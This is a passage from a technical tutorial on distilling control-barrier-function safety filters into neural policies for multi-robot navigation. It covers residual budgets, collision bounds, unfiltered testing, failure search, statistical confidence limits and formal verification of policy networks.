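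With an excess of 0.3 m/s, the resting point would be at h = −0.1 m, behind the wall. A robot that starts at h = 0.2 m and is always 0.3 m/s too fast hits the wall on the 16th step. If it is only occasionally that fast, it may never crash, but the budget no longer rules out a crash.

The full sum allows larger errors if they are short. For a robot at the edge of the margin with no earlier violations, these are the largest excess speeds that don't take it past the wall:

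| How long the excess lasts | Largest excess speed |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.50 m/s |
| 2 steps | 0.81 m/s |
| 5 steps | 0.40 m/s |
| 10 steps | 0.28 m/s |
| Indefinitely | 0.225 m/s |

An engineer can track this with one number per constraint, S, which starts at zero and is replaced by 0.85S + 0.05ν after every step. As long as S stays at or below 0.075 m, the robot cannot have hit the wall.

### Why the errors do not accumulate

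In general imitation learning, one mistake can lead to many more. Here each error's effect on the bound shrinks by 15% per step, so only about 4% remains after one second. This happens because the constraint tightens as h falls, so a policy that stays within a fixed distance of the constraint has to slow down, and eventually retreat, as it gets closer to the wall.

Safety is also an easier goal than imitation. In the hard tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, a learner that only had to keep the system stable could always output zero. A distilled policy can take a different path from its teacher's and still be safe, as long as h stays above −ρ.

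Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, make a similar argument about learners that copy a robust barrier controller. A run can leave the enlarged safe set only by crossing its boundary, and the learner has labelled examples near that boundary. Their guarantee requires an example close to every point on the boundary of the original safe set, small errors on those examples, and a limit on how quickly the network's output changes between them. Gadipudi and colleagues don't need the last condition because they directly assume a bound on the residual at the visited states.

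That assumption leaves out the rest of the compounding problem. Errors don't build up in h, but they can still build up as the robot drifts into unfamiliar states, because the proof doesn't limit how much the residual grows there. Ross and colleagues address this problem with DAgger. The guarantee in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* covers only the training states, so it has the same gap.

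The bound also requires an action error to have a limited effect on h. Kolathaya and Ames give a counterexample in which x changes at the rate −x + x²u and has to stay at or below 2. The action u = 0 is safe. But if x starts at 2 and a constant error of 1 is added to u, x grows without limit, because the effect of the error grows with x². For velocity-controlled robots, ‖a‖ is constant, so the effect of an error can't grow in this way.

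### From the average residual to a collision probability

Training gives an average residual over sampled states, but the budget applies to every step of a run. Gadipudi and colleagues connect the two with a coverage constant C. They assume that at every step, the deployed robot is at most C times as likely to be in any given set of states as training is to sample a state from that set. For example, if 1% of the training samples lie within 5 cm of the wall, and the deployed robot has a 3% chance of being there at a given step, C must be at least 3. If training never samples a region that the robot can reach, no finite C works.

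Under this assumption, the mean squared residual at any step of deployment is at most C times its mean on the training states. The fading sum S from the wall example then has an RMS value of at most √C·RMS(ν)/α. By Markov's inequality, the chance that S exceeds ρ is at most its mean square divided by ρ². So for each constraint and each step,

P(collision) ≤ C · RMS(ν)² / (αρ)²

The chance of a collision at some point in T steps is at most T times this.

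To evaluate the bound, it is important not to mix up the constraints. Obstacles and walls have a margin of 0.075 m, but pairs of robots have one of 0.2 m and so a larger budget. Their measured coverage differs too. The audit gives one RMS residual for each policy, the larger of the values for the two groups, so it is a safe upper figure for both. For the locally sensing policies with five robots and four obstacles, the results are:

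| | Obstacles and walls | Pairs of robots |
|---|---|---|
| Residual budget αρ | 0.225 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Largest measured C | 0.83 | 8 |
| RMS residual on training states | at most 0.05 m/s | at most 0.05 m/s |
| Collision bound per step | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Collision bound over 1,000 steps | over 100% | over 100% |

The bound for an episode is therefore uninformative, although these policies collided in only 0.7% of test episodes. The RMS residual would have to fall below 0.002 m/s, around 30 times lower than it was, to bring the episode bound for a single obstacle down to 5%. A team of five robots with four obstacles also has 50 constraints, and a bound for the whole team would have to add up the bounds for each one.

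The bound is looser when it is computed from the loss instead of the measured residual. The loss only limits the residual to 0.49 m/s, which gives a bound of 390% for an obstacle in a single step. Gadipudi and colleagues write that the training loss certifies the safety of the policy without its filter. The inequality is correct, but at the losses they reached, the bound is too loose to be useful.

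Most of the slack comes from Markov's inequality, which allows for the worst distribution with a given mean square, and from adding up the risk at each step as if it were a new chance of collision. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) avoids the second problem by bounding the probability of ever leaving the safe set within K steps. The method requires the barrier condition to hold on average at every step, with limits on the size and variance of the random deviations. A network that is consistently too fast at some state doesn't meet this requirement. The bound also depends on cᴷh₀, which is practically zero for c = 0.85 and K = 1,000, so here it would also be close to 100%.

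### Measuring the coverage constant

The proof only requires the mean squared residual during deployment to be at most C times its mean on the training states, which is weaker than the full coverage assumption. The ratio of these two means can be measured. C can therefore be below 1 for obstacles and walls, since the training states include many near-collisions and are harder than most states the robot meets.

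But measuring C this way requires running the policy without the filter, and an engineer who does that can count the collisions directly. The ratio is more useful for diagnosis, because it shows whether the sampled states were hard enough and which group of constraints needs more hard states. The value of 8 for pairs suggests that training should sample more close encounters between robots.

Gadipudi and colleagues averaged the ratio over windows of 50 steps, which makes it less noisy but can hide short bursts. A robot that drives at the wall at 2 m/s breaks the constraint for only about seven steps before it hits. Its mean squared residual over a 50-step window is about a seventh of the mean over those seven steps.

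For obstacles and walls, the coverage assumption can refer to what a single robot observes instead of the state of the whole team. The assumption is then easier to satisfy in a large team, because training doesn't have to cover every arrangement of distant robots.

### The audit of 75 policies

To check the chain, Gadipudi and colleagues rebuilt the training distribution for each of 75 policies, 21 controlling velocity and 54 controlling acceleration, and ran 100 episodes per policy without the filter. The inequality between label error and residual held in all 68 million cases. For velocity control, the one-step inequality for h held in all 28 million cases before a first collision. The fading sum exceeded the margin before each of the 724 collisions of velocity-controlled robots, as the theorem requires.

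These checks mainly test the code, since the inequalities are proved. The rank correlations are more informative because they show whether a policy with a lower loss tends to be safer. A rank correlation of 1 means that two quantities put the policies in the same order. Across the 21 velocity-controlled policies, the rank correlation was 0.97 between loss and label error, 0.98 between label error and residual on the training states, and 0.88 between residual and collision rate. Between loss and collision rate, it was 0.86.

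So the loss ranks policies well, even though the bound is useless as a probability. But the 21 policies came from scenes of different difficulty and included some from SAC and CBF-RL, which did much worse. A crowded scene can raise both the loss and the number of collisions, so the two may be less correlated among similar policies for one scene.

These are some of the results for velocity control. The last two rows are single training runs.

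| Policy | Robots and obstacles | RMS residual, training states | RMS residual, deployed | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, local sensing | 5 and 4 | 0.05 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.7% |
| The same policies, not retrained | 16 and 2 | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 16.3% |
| Full method, whole scene observed | 8 and 4 | 0.13 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 10.7% |
| SAC | 3 and 4 | 0.78 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 100.0% |
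| CBF-RL | 3 and 4 | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s | 22.0% |

The second row clearly shows poor coverage. The network and its training loss are the same as in the first row, but the larger team reaches states where the mean squared residual is about 12 times higher.

### A low average with many collisions

CBF-RL, the multi-robot version of the method by Yang and colleagues, had the lowest average residual in the table when deployed, yet it collided in 22% of episodes.

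The wall example shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot runs 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each. It obeys the constraint except at the end of 22 episodes, when it drives into the wall at 2 m/s. During each of these approaches, its residual rises from 0.2 to 2 m/s over seven steps, and the squares of those seven residuals add up to 11. The mean square over all 100,000 steps is 22 × 11 / 100,000 = 0.0024, so the RMS residual is 0.05 m/s. A policy that is always 0.05 m/s too fast has the same RMS residual, but it never collides or gets more than 1.7 cm into the margin.

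Something similar probably happened with CBF-RL. Its robots rarely reached their goals, so they may have spent most of each episode in places where the constraint was easy to satisfy. The SAC policy's residual was also a poor guide to its collision rate. With eight robots, it had the same deployed residual as the full method, 0.13 m/s, but it collided in every episode, while the full method collided in 10.7% of them.

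The residual on the training states was around 0.8 m/s for both policies, which would have been enough to reveal a problem with each. Ranking the policies by this residual would have been misleading, because CBF-RL's was slightly higher but SAC collided far more often. The highest value of the fading sum S in each episode is a better statistic for judging a deployed policy than any average, because a collision requires a high value. The number of test episodes limits how rare a violation the engineer can expect to find.

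### Pairs of robots

For two robots, the residual depends on both actions. Gadipudi and colleagues base a guarantee on the split described earlier, which gives each robot a share of αh/2 of the permitted approach speed. A robot's violation is how far it exceeds its share. The pair's residual is at most the sum of the two violations, so no two robots collide if every robot keeps its violation towards every neighbour below αρ/2 at every step.

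With α = 3 per second and a pair margin of 0.2 m, each robot's violation must stay below 0.3 m/s. At h = 0.2 m, each robot's share of the allowed closing speed is also 0.3 m/s, so it can approach at any speed below 0.6 m/s without losing the guarantee. Each robot can check this from its own action and its measured distance to the neighbour.

The guarantee also requires each robot to sense its neighbours early enough. The robots in these experiments had a sensing range of 2.5 m, a radius of 0.15 m and a top speed of 2.83 m/s along a diagonal. When a neighbour is just out of range, h is 2 m and the robot's share is 3 m/s, which is above its top speed. The robot therefore can't violate a pair constraint with a neighbour it hasn't sensed, but it could if its sensing range were below about 2.4 m.

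### Robots that control their acceleration

The inequality between label error and residual also holds for acceleration control, but the step from residual to barrier is harder. The action now changes h only through the velocity. The filter applies the barrier idea twice, with gains α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 4 per second, so the proof needs two nested sums. For a robot that starts at rest in the safe set, Gadipudi and colleagues get

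h_t ≥ −ν̄ / (α₁α₂(1 + α₁Δt)) − Γ

where ν̄ is now an acceleration and Γ is an error caused by the time step. If Γ were zero, the margin of 0.1 m would give a residual budget of 0.88 m/s². The RMS residual on the training states, which include some with no safe action, was already above that.

The size of Γ depends on the speed and on the shape of the obstacle. Putting the experiments' settings into the formula, with the smallest obstacle at a radius of 0.4 m and the largest at 1.2 m, gives:

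| Situation | Time step | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat wall | 0.05 s | 0.009 m |
| Smallest obstacle, 1 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.090 m |
| Largest obstacle, 2 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.14 m |
| Smallest obstacle, 2 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.44 m |
| Smallest obstacle, 2 m/s | 0.01 s | 0.078 m |

At a flat wall, the guarantee still holds, with a budget of about 0.8 m/s². Near a round obstacle at 2 m/s, Γ is larger than the whole margin, so even a policy with zero residual has no guarantee. The filter's constraint includes a term for the way a round obstacle curves away from a robot passing it. This term allows the robot to accelerate more towards the obstacle, but the direction to the obstacle changes while the robot holds that acceleration for a full step.

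The problem also appears in simulation, where Gadipudi and colleagues found that sideways approaches used up 0.08 to 0.10 m of the 0.1 m margin, while head-on approaches used none. A shorter time step would help, as the table shows, and so would a wider margin or a lower speed limit near obstacles. The bound also assumes that the robot never reaches its speed limit, which training does not ensure. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on test runs rather than the bound to judge whether their acceleration-controlled policies are safe.

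## Testing the policy with the filter switched off

Theoretical bounds are usually too loose to show that a policy is safe over a whole episode, so the engineer has to run it without the filter and count the failures, starting in simulation. A sensible order is to log the filter's corrections without applying them, then vary the starting states and conditions, and then search deliberately for failures, so that the engineer knows where the policy is weakest before running it on hardware.

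### Logging corrections without applying them

In the first test, the policy drives the simulated robot while the filter runs in the background. The policy should act as it will at deployment, which usually means taking the mean of its action distribution. Gadipudi and colleagues tested their policies this way and recorded the label error and each constraint's residual and barrier value h at every step. The engineer can also use the residuals to compute the fading sum S, whose peak shows how close an episode could have come to a collision. Computing residuals doesn't require a solver, so logging them takes little compute even for large teams.

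Only a run with the filter off shows what the policy does in places the filter keeps the robot out of, so logging the same numbers with the filter active is not a substitute. For example, a policy that is always 0.15 m/s too fast settles 5 cm inside the safety margin at the wall, where the filtered robot never goes.

The simulator can also repeat each episode from the same start with the filter active. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) compares such matched episodes for policies that control robot arms. On one benchmark, the filter's lookahead still runs during the unfiltered episodes but does not intervene. With an exact simulator, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, but in each comparison up to seven episodes were safe without the filter and unsafe with it. Matched episodes show where a distilled policy still needs the filter. If the policy crashes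 from the same start with and without the filter, the crash may have been unavoidable.

### Varying the starts and conditions

Episodes from ordinary starting states give an estimate of how often accidents will happen in normal use, but they contain few close calls. Episodes that start near the boundary of the safe set contain many more. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) begins testing at the boundaries of the test space, because failures often occur at extreme combinations of conditions. It then searches the interior, since nonlinear effects can cause failures there too. For an acceleration-controlled robot near a wall, the test space might consist of distance from the wall, speed and sensor error. Combining the highest and lowest values of each gives eight corner cases to run first.

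The engineer should then change one condition at a time. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies as black boxes, running 10,000 simulated episodes for each policy and condition. The results here are for a policy that had to reach a goal without exceeding a limit on safety violations, and that had learned safety from an adjustable penalty, not from a filter. The noise is scaled to the range of each sensor reading or action.

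| Condition | Goal not reached | Safety limit exceeded | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 10% noise on actions | 0.9% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% noise on sensors | 31.0% | 11.2% | 38.9% |
| 10% noise on sensors | 62.0% | 15.2% | 67.4% |

The policy tolerated noisy actions almost perfectly and failed badly with noisy sensors. A single combined noise test would have hidden this difference.

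If a sensor always overestimates the distance to the wall by 5 cm, a policy that otherwise copies the filter exactly drives 0.15 m/s too fast. This residual is within the budget of 0.225 m/s, which an error of 7.5 cm would use up. The test program has to compute the residual from the true distance, because the faulty reading would give a residual of zero.

The log also needs the action that the motors executed, because a delayed robot can crash even when every command satisfies the constraint. Suppose a policy always commands the fastest speed the filter allows, and the robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s from a metre away. If the motors execute each command two time steps late, the robot still slows down in time. If they execute it five steps late, the robot hits the wall, because it is still following commands from up to half a metre further back. GS and colleagues tested delays of one, two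 and five steps on a simulated car, along with changes in mass, friction and layout. Their best policy for the car coped with some random variation in its dynamics but was unreliable with delayed actions.

### Searching for failures

Random testing becomes inefficient once failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot policy that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 episodes. Finding one failure takes about 2,800 episodes on average, and finding a hundred takes about 280,000.

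*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested two targeted searches on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In each simulated episode, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the search chose errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Neither search required knowledge of how the planner worked, so both would also suit a neural policy.

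The first method, adaptive stress testing, trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary picks an error a at every step and receives these rewards:

- log p(a) at each ordinary step, where p is the probability density of that error under an assumed noise model
- 0 if the episode ends in a collision
- −5,000 − 1,000d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the vehicles.

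The distance term guides the adversary towards collisions before it has caused any. The log p(a) term favours collisions that need only plausible errors. Without such a term, the search could find crashes that happen only when the truck's sensors are wildly wrong, and almost any vehicle would crash under those conditions.

The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model to produce whole sequences of errors. It simulates 500 random sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and trains the model on those. It then samples new sequences from the model and repeats the process. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced the method and found that, on five test problems, its samples matched the true distribution of failures better than those from earlier methods.

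| Method | Test episodes | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0.0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Each search also used 1,000 training episodes, so the saving is smaller than the table suggests. But both searches found real weaknesses, while 2,000 random episodes found none. The adversary caused far more collisions, but they tended to follow similar patterns and depended on errors that were less likely to occur. Diffusion-based sampling found more varied collisions, with errors about as likely as ordinary noise. Of its nine collisions, four could not have been avoided by braking and five were the planner's fault. Warner and colleagues did not test whether any of these failures also occur on a real truck.

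To search for failures of a distilled policy, the engineer can replace the distance d with the lowest h or the peak of S. Suppose the wall robot starts at the edge of the margin and sets its speed to three times its measured distance. If each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the errors mostly cancel, and h varies by only about 1.4 cm. The chance that the robot is at the wall at any given step is below one in ten million. An ideal adversary would find the most likely way to get there, which is a run of overestimates that grow steadily to about 14 cm. An engineer who knows that the sensor drifts can see that such a run is much more likely than the independent-noise model implies.

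The search should cover starting states as well as disturbances. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing autonomous driving, adds an evolutionary search over starting conditions to a learned adversary. It found up to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone with the same number of tests.

A targeted search chooses some scenarios more often than they occur in normal use, so to estimate an accident rate, the engineer has to weight each failure by its scenario's probability in normal use divided by its probability in the search. Suppose 1% of ordinary episodes start within 5 cm of the margin, but the test draws half of its 1,000 episodes from there. If 20 of those 500 episodes end in a collision and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 20 × (0.01/0.5)/1,000 = 0.04%. A single collision among the other 500 would add about 0.2 percentage points, because each of them has a weight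 of 1.98. Such estimates are correct on average but can be far off in any one test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a limited number of samples.

Simulated failures can also help to choose hardware tests. The method in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to predict which scenarios will fail on the real system. It corrects these predictions after each batch of real tests, because a simulator can produce failures that would not happen in reality and miss others that would. It also favours scenarios unlike those already tested. The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

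### Measures that mislead

A low number of interventions during filtered runs is weak evidence that the policy is safe on its own, because the filter prevents the consequences of each mistake. Without the filter, one step at 1.6 m/s from the edge of the margin takes the robot into the wall. In a filtered run, the same proposed action counts as one intervention among thousands of uneventful steps. Zero interventions is much stronger evidence, but only for the starting states and conditions in those runs.

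Return is also a poor measure of a policy's safety. With the filter on, return can't reveal unsafe proposals because of the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe. Even with the filter off, a policy can earn a good return while committing violations, as happened in the drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. The reward that Gadipudi and colleagues use shows how. A robot gets between 300 and 450 points for reaching its goal and loses 30 for hitting an obstacle or another robot, so a policy can score well while colliding often, as their SAC policy did.

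The average residual misleads too, as CBF-RL's low value in the audit showed, so the peak of S is a better guide.

Yang and colleagues report that their policy succeeded without the filter in 92.7% of environments, but they don't say how many of the remaining 7.3% were collisions rather than timeouts. The two kinds of failure need different fixes, and usually only collisions are dangerous.

GS and colleagues argue for a combined measure, which counts an episode as a failure if the policy either misses its goal or breaks the safety limit, because a policy can avoid every violation by ending its task immediately. In their tests on a simulated car, one policy broke the safety limit in 19.5% of episodes without sensor noise and 13.8% with 10% noise. But the noise also took the policy from always completing the task to failing it in 80.7% of episodes, so it was hardly safer in any useful sense.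 It is best to report collisions, timeouts and the combined rate separately.

### What a clean record proves

If N independent episodes contain no collision, the upper confidence limit on the collision rate is

p_max = 1 − δ^(1/N)

where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. At this rate, a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. For large N, the limit is close to 3/N. Solving for N gives the number of clean episodes needed for a chosen limit p:

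N = ln δ / ln(1 − p)

If there were k collisions, the corresponding Clopper–Pearson limit is the rate at which k or fewer would occur with probability δ. The required number of episodes then rises quickly:

| Limit at 95% confidence | No collisions | One collision | Two collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Gadipudi and colleagues' locally sensing policies had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, which gives an upper limit of about 0.17% on the collision rate. That limit applies to the average over eighteen policies, three trained in each of six settings and each tested for 100 episodes. For a single setting, with 300 episodes, the limit is about 1%, and for a single policy, with 100 episodes, it is about 3%. A policy that collides in 2% of episodes would still have a 13% chance of completing 100 episodes without a collision.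 *Memory Without Curation* (2026) similarly notes that pooling results from different robot tasks treats the outcomes as interchangeable even though their success rates differ.

An engineer who plans to train a new policy also has to consider variation between training runs. Even if all three training runs produce good policies, the training method could still produce a bad one up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. Running more episodes with the same three policies would not lower this limit.

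These episodes lasted at most 50 seconds each, so the whole record covers at most 25 hours of simulated operation. Even when pooled, the results can't rule out a collision rate of about one every eight hours.

Several common practices make the limits too optimistic:

- Testing many settings gives more chances for a lucky clean record. For the limits on all eighteen policies to hold together with 95% confidence, a simple correction divides δ by 18, which raises each limit from 3% to 5.7%. GS and colleagues apply this correction across their noise settings.
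- Using the same episodes to choose a policy and to evaluate it favours policies that were lucky in those episodes. The final test needs new random seeds.
- Adding episodes until the limit looks good enough invalidates the formula. GS and colleagues suggest extending a test only while certification still looks feasible, but stopping as soon as the policy passes requires a sequential test designed for repeated checks. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot policies.
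- Hardware trials may share a room, an operator or a battery problem, in which case they are not independent.

None of these corrections makes the limit apply to conditions outside the test. A clean record with three robots says little about twenty.

### More robots than in training

Gadipudi and colleagues took acceleration-controlled policies trained with three robots and ran them, without retraining, in teams of up to twenty. The robots either started on a circle and all had to cross its centre, or had random starts and goals. Each result comes from 300 episodes.

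With up to eight robots, there were no collisions in either layout. In the random layout, the collision rate stayed below 1% up to sixteen robots and reached 3.3% at twenty, while over 99% of robots reached their goals. In the circle layout, collisions appeared only beyond twelve robots. Most of these were with obstacles, where the safety margin is smaller than between robots. The increase is real, but its size is uncertain. The true rate could still be 1% at eight robots, where no collisions occurred, and up to about 5.6% at twenty, where ten occurred.

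Crowded tests can also reveal differences that easier tests miss. Gadipudi and colleagues trained thirteen versions of the method with different settings. All thirteen were collision-free with three robots, so the collision results from that test could not help choose between them. With sixteen robots, not all were collision-free.

### Tests on real robots

Gadipudi and colleagues also flew their policies without the filter on Crazyflies, which are small quadrotors. Three or five drones flew at a fixed height in a scaled-down copy of the simulated arena. Cameras around the room measured their positions, and a laptop ran the policy for each drone ten times a second.

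In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. No two drones came closer than 18 cm between centres in these flights, and their propellers touch at 13 cm. In the remaining flight, which had four obstacles in a tight row, two drones met in the central opening, and the policy commanded positions that were closer and closer together until the drones touched. The drones followed their commands to within 2.4 cm in almost every measurement, so the researchers attribute the contact to the policy and not to poor tracking.

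One contact in 18 flights gives an upper limit of about 24% on the contact rate, and even that treats flights with different layouts and policies as equivalent. Three of the flights also used virtual obstacles. The flights are still useful evidence that the policies can cope with real aerodynamics and control errors. But the drones flew at less than 0.4 m/s along each axis. Each policy also received accurate positions from the cameras, so the flights didn't test safety with noisy onboard sensors.

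Yang and colleagues also tested CBF-RL without a filter on a Unitree G1 humanoid. In one test, an operator commanded the robot to walk into obstacles, which it located with a depth camera and avoided by changing its own velocity. In another, the robot climbed stairs without seeing them, using only its internal sensors. The barrier function for this task measures the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, because catching a toe on the riser is a common failure. The robot climbed wooden steps 14 cm high and two kinds of outdoor concrete stairs. It also climbed 30 cm steps, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without CBF-RL.

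These demonstrations show that a policy can keep some of the safe behavior it learned in training on a complicated real robot, even when it receives a dangerous command. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of trials, so the demonstrations can't establish how often the policy fails. Even 20 trials without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 13.9%, and 50 would put it at 5.8%. The stair comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the training filter from that of the reward penalty. The barrier covers only one way to fail, so a low residual on the stairs would not mean that the robot is unlikely to fall.

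### Finding the cause of a failure

When an unfiltered policy fails, the engineer should compare its label error on the sampled training states with its error on the states it visited. The audit by Gadipudi and colleagues gives the error for the whole team, which grows with the number of robots, so dividing it by the square root of that number gives a fairer comparison across team sizes. These results are for velocity-controlled robots, and the last row comes from a single training run.

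| Policy | Robots and obstacles | Error per robot, training states | Error per robot, deployed | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensing | 5 and 4 | 0.22 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 0.7% |
| The same policies, not retrained | 16 and 2 | 0.22 m/s | 0.43 m/s | 16.3% |
| Whole scene observed | 3 and 8 | 1.14 m/s | 1.13 m/s | 98.0% |

A large error on both sets of states, as in the last row, suggests under-training or a network that is too small. The loss may still be falling, and the policy will often fail to match the labels even at states it has seen many times. Longer training or a larger network should help, but adding more kinds of training states probably won't, because the policy can't yet fit the ones it has.

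If the error is small on the training states and much larger in deployment, the training data probably lacks some of the states the policy reaches in deployment. Failures then cluster in particular situations, such as crowds or narrow gaps. The engineer can test this by labelling the states just before the failures and training on some of them. If the error also falls on similar states left out of training, the missing data was the cause.

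Missing information, like under-training, causes a large error on both sets of states, but neither longer training nor a larger network reduces this error. The log will contain nearly identical observations with very different labels. Missing information can be tested for by training a temporary copy of the policy with the hidden information, such as the neighbours' goals, as an extra input. If the error drops sharply, the original policy lacked that information. It may need better sensors or communication, or it may only need to leave more room.

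An engineer could apply these checks to the failed drone flight by recreating the tight row in simulation and querying the filter as the two drones approach the opening. If the policy's error is unusually large there, and training on similar gaps removes it, the training states lacked narrow openings. If the correct action depends on where the other drone is going, more examples won't be enough.

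## Proving the policy safe over a whole region of states

A test checks individual states, so it can miss unsafe states between them. Verification software instead computes bounds that hold at every state in a region. For a distilled policy, the engineer must prove that everywhere in the region, the network's own action satisfies the filter's constraint or violates it by less than the residual budget. If the robot also can't leave the region, it can't hit anything, and the engineer no longer needs an assumption about coverage. So far, such proofs are practical only for small networks and systems with few state variables.

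### A proof by hand

Suppose training has produced a policy that drives towards the wall at 2.5h + 0.1 m/s, up to a cap of 2 m/s. The filter's limit is 3h, so below the cap the excess speed is

(2.5h + 0.1) − 3h = 0.1 − 0.5h

This is zero at h = 0.2 m and negative at larger h. The cap takes effect at h = 0.76 m, where the filter already allows 2.28 m/s. A test confined to h ≥ 0.2 m therefore finds no violation, however many states it samples.

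Closer to the wall, the excess grows to 0.1 m/s at the edge of the margin and 0.1375 m/s at the wall, where h = −0.075 m. This last value is the largest excess in the region and is within the limit of 0.225 m/s. If the robot starts in the safe set, the bound h ≥ −ν̄/α gives h ≥ −0.1375/3 ≈ −0.046 m, so the robot never reaches the wall.

The robot's exact motion is consistent with this result. Each step changes h to 0.875h − 0.005, so its distance from −0.04 m shrinks by 12.5%. A robot that starts at h = 0.2 m enters the margin on the 14th step and comes to rest at h = −0.04 m, 3.5 cm from the wall.

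*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the usual barrier condition, without a budget, for a trained controller. This policy fails that condition everywhere between the edge of the margin and h = 0.2 m, although the robot never touches the wall. An engineer who allows for the budget can accept the policy, but the proof then has to cover the margin too, because the robot can enter it.

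### Bounding the output of a network

With hundreds of neurons, the excess no longer has a simple formula, so software has to bound it. The wall policy is small enough to show how. It is a network with one ReLU neuron:

u = 2 − ReLU(1.9 − 2.5h)

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes the range of each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. For h between −0.075 and 2 m, the neuron's input lies between −3.1 and 2.09, its output between 0 and 2.09, and the policy's speed between −0.09 and 2 m/s. The filter's lowest limit in the region is −0.225 m/s, so the policy exceeds the limit by at most 2.225 m/s. This bound is correct but useless, because it compares the policy's speed far from the wall with the filter's limit at the wall.

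Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping track of how the output depends on h. When a neuron's input y can have either sign, the software replaces the ReLU with a line above it and a line below it. The lower line is

ReLU(y) ≥ s·y, for any s between 0 and 1.

With s = 1, the speed is at most 2.5h + 0.1 and the excess is at most 0.1 − 0.5h. This bounds the excess at 0.1375 m/s, which completes the proof in one pass. With s = 0, the bound is 2.225 m/s again. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, can optimise these slopes. In a deeper network, it starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the state. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

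### Splitting the region into cells

If a bound is too loose, the software splits the region and bounds each part separately. This makes even the interval method work at the wall:

| Range of h | Highest speed | Lowest limit | Bound on the excess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.075 to 2 m | 2 m/s | −0.225 m/s | 2.225 m/s | split |
| −0.075 to 0.2 m | 0.6 m/s | −0.225 m/s | 0.825 m/s | split |
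| −0.075 to −0.045 m | −0.0125 m/s | −0.225 m/s | 0.2125 m/s | proved |
| 0.2 to 0.28 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.2 m/s | proved |
| 0.6 to 2 m | 2 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s | proved |

Ten well-chosen cells are enough for the whole region. Cells next to the wall, where the excess is closest to the budget, must be narrower than 3.5 cm. A single cell covers everything beyond 0.6 m.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. At ten cells per variable, four variables need 10,000 cells and eight need 100 million. Li and colleagues process tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor. They usually split along the variable whose range, multiplied by its slope in the linear bound, is largest. Their software first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries a single bound over the whole region, and splits the region only if both are inconclusive.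 It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

Sampling can also support a proof if the engineer knows how fast the excess can change between samples, but the required number of samples still rises exponentially with the number of state variables in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025). No known exact method is fast for every network, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete (*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, 2025).

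### What verifiers have managed

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verified barrier functions that were themselves neural networks. They compared their method with dReal, a solver that works on the exact nonlinear formulas. Each row is one benchmark:

| Neurons per layer | Time, linear bounds | Cells examined | Time, dReal |
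|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | n/a |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | n/a |

These times come from a desktop computer with an old consumer graphics card. Proofs for networks with two layers of 64 neurons took from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes, so network size is a poor predictor of proof difficulty. The slowest benchmark was probably a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables, while several of the others have only two.

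Vertovec and colleagues show that at every state in the safe set, some available action satisfies the barrier condition. In distillation, this result applies to the teacher, and a proof about the student has to show that the action its network chooses at each of those states satisfies the condition.

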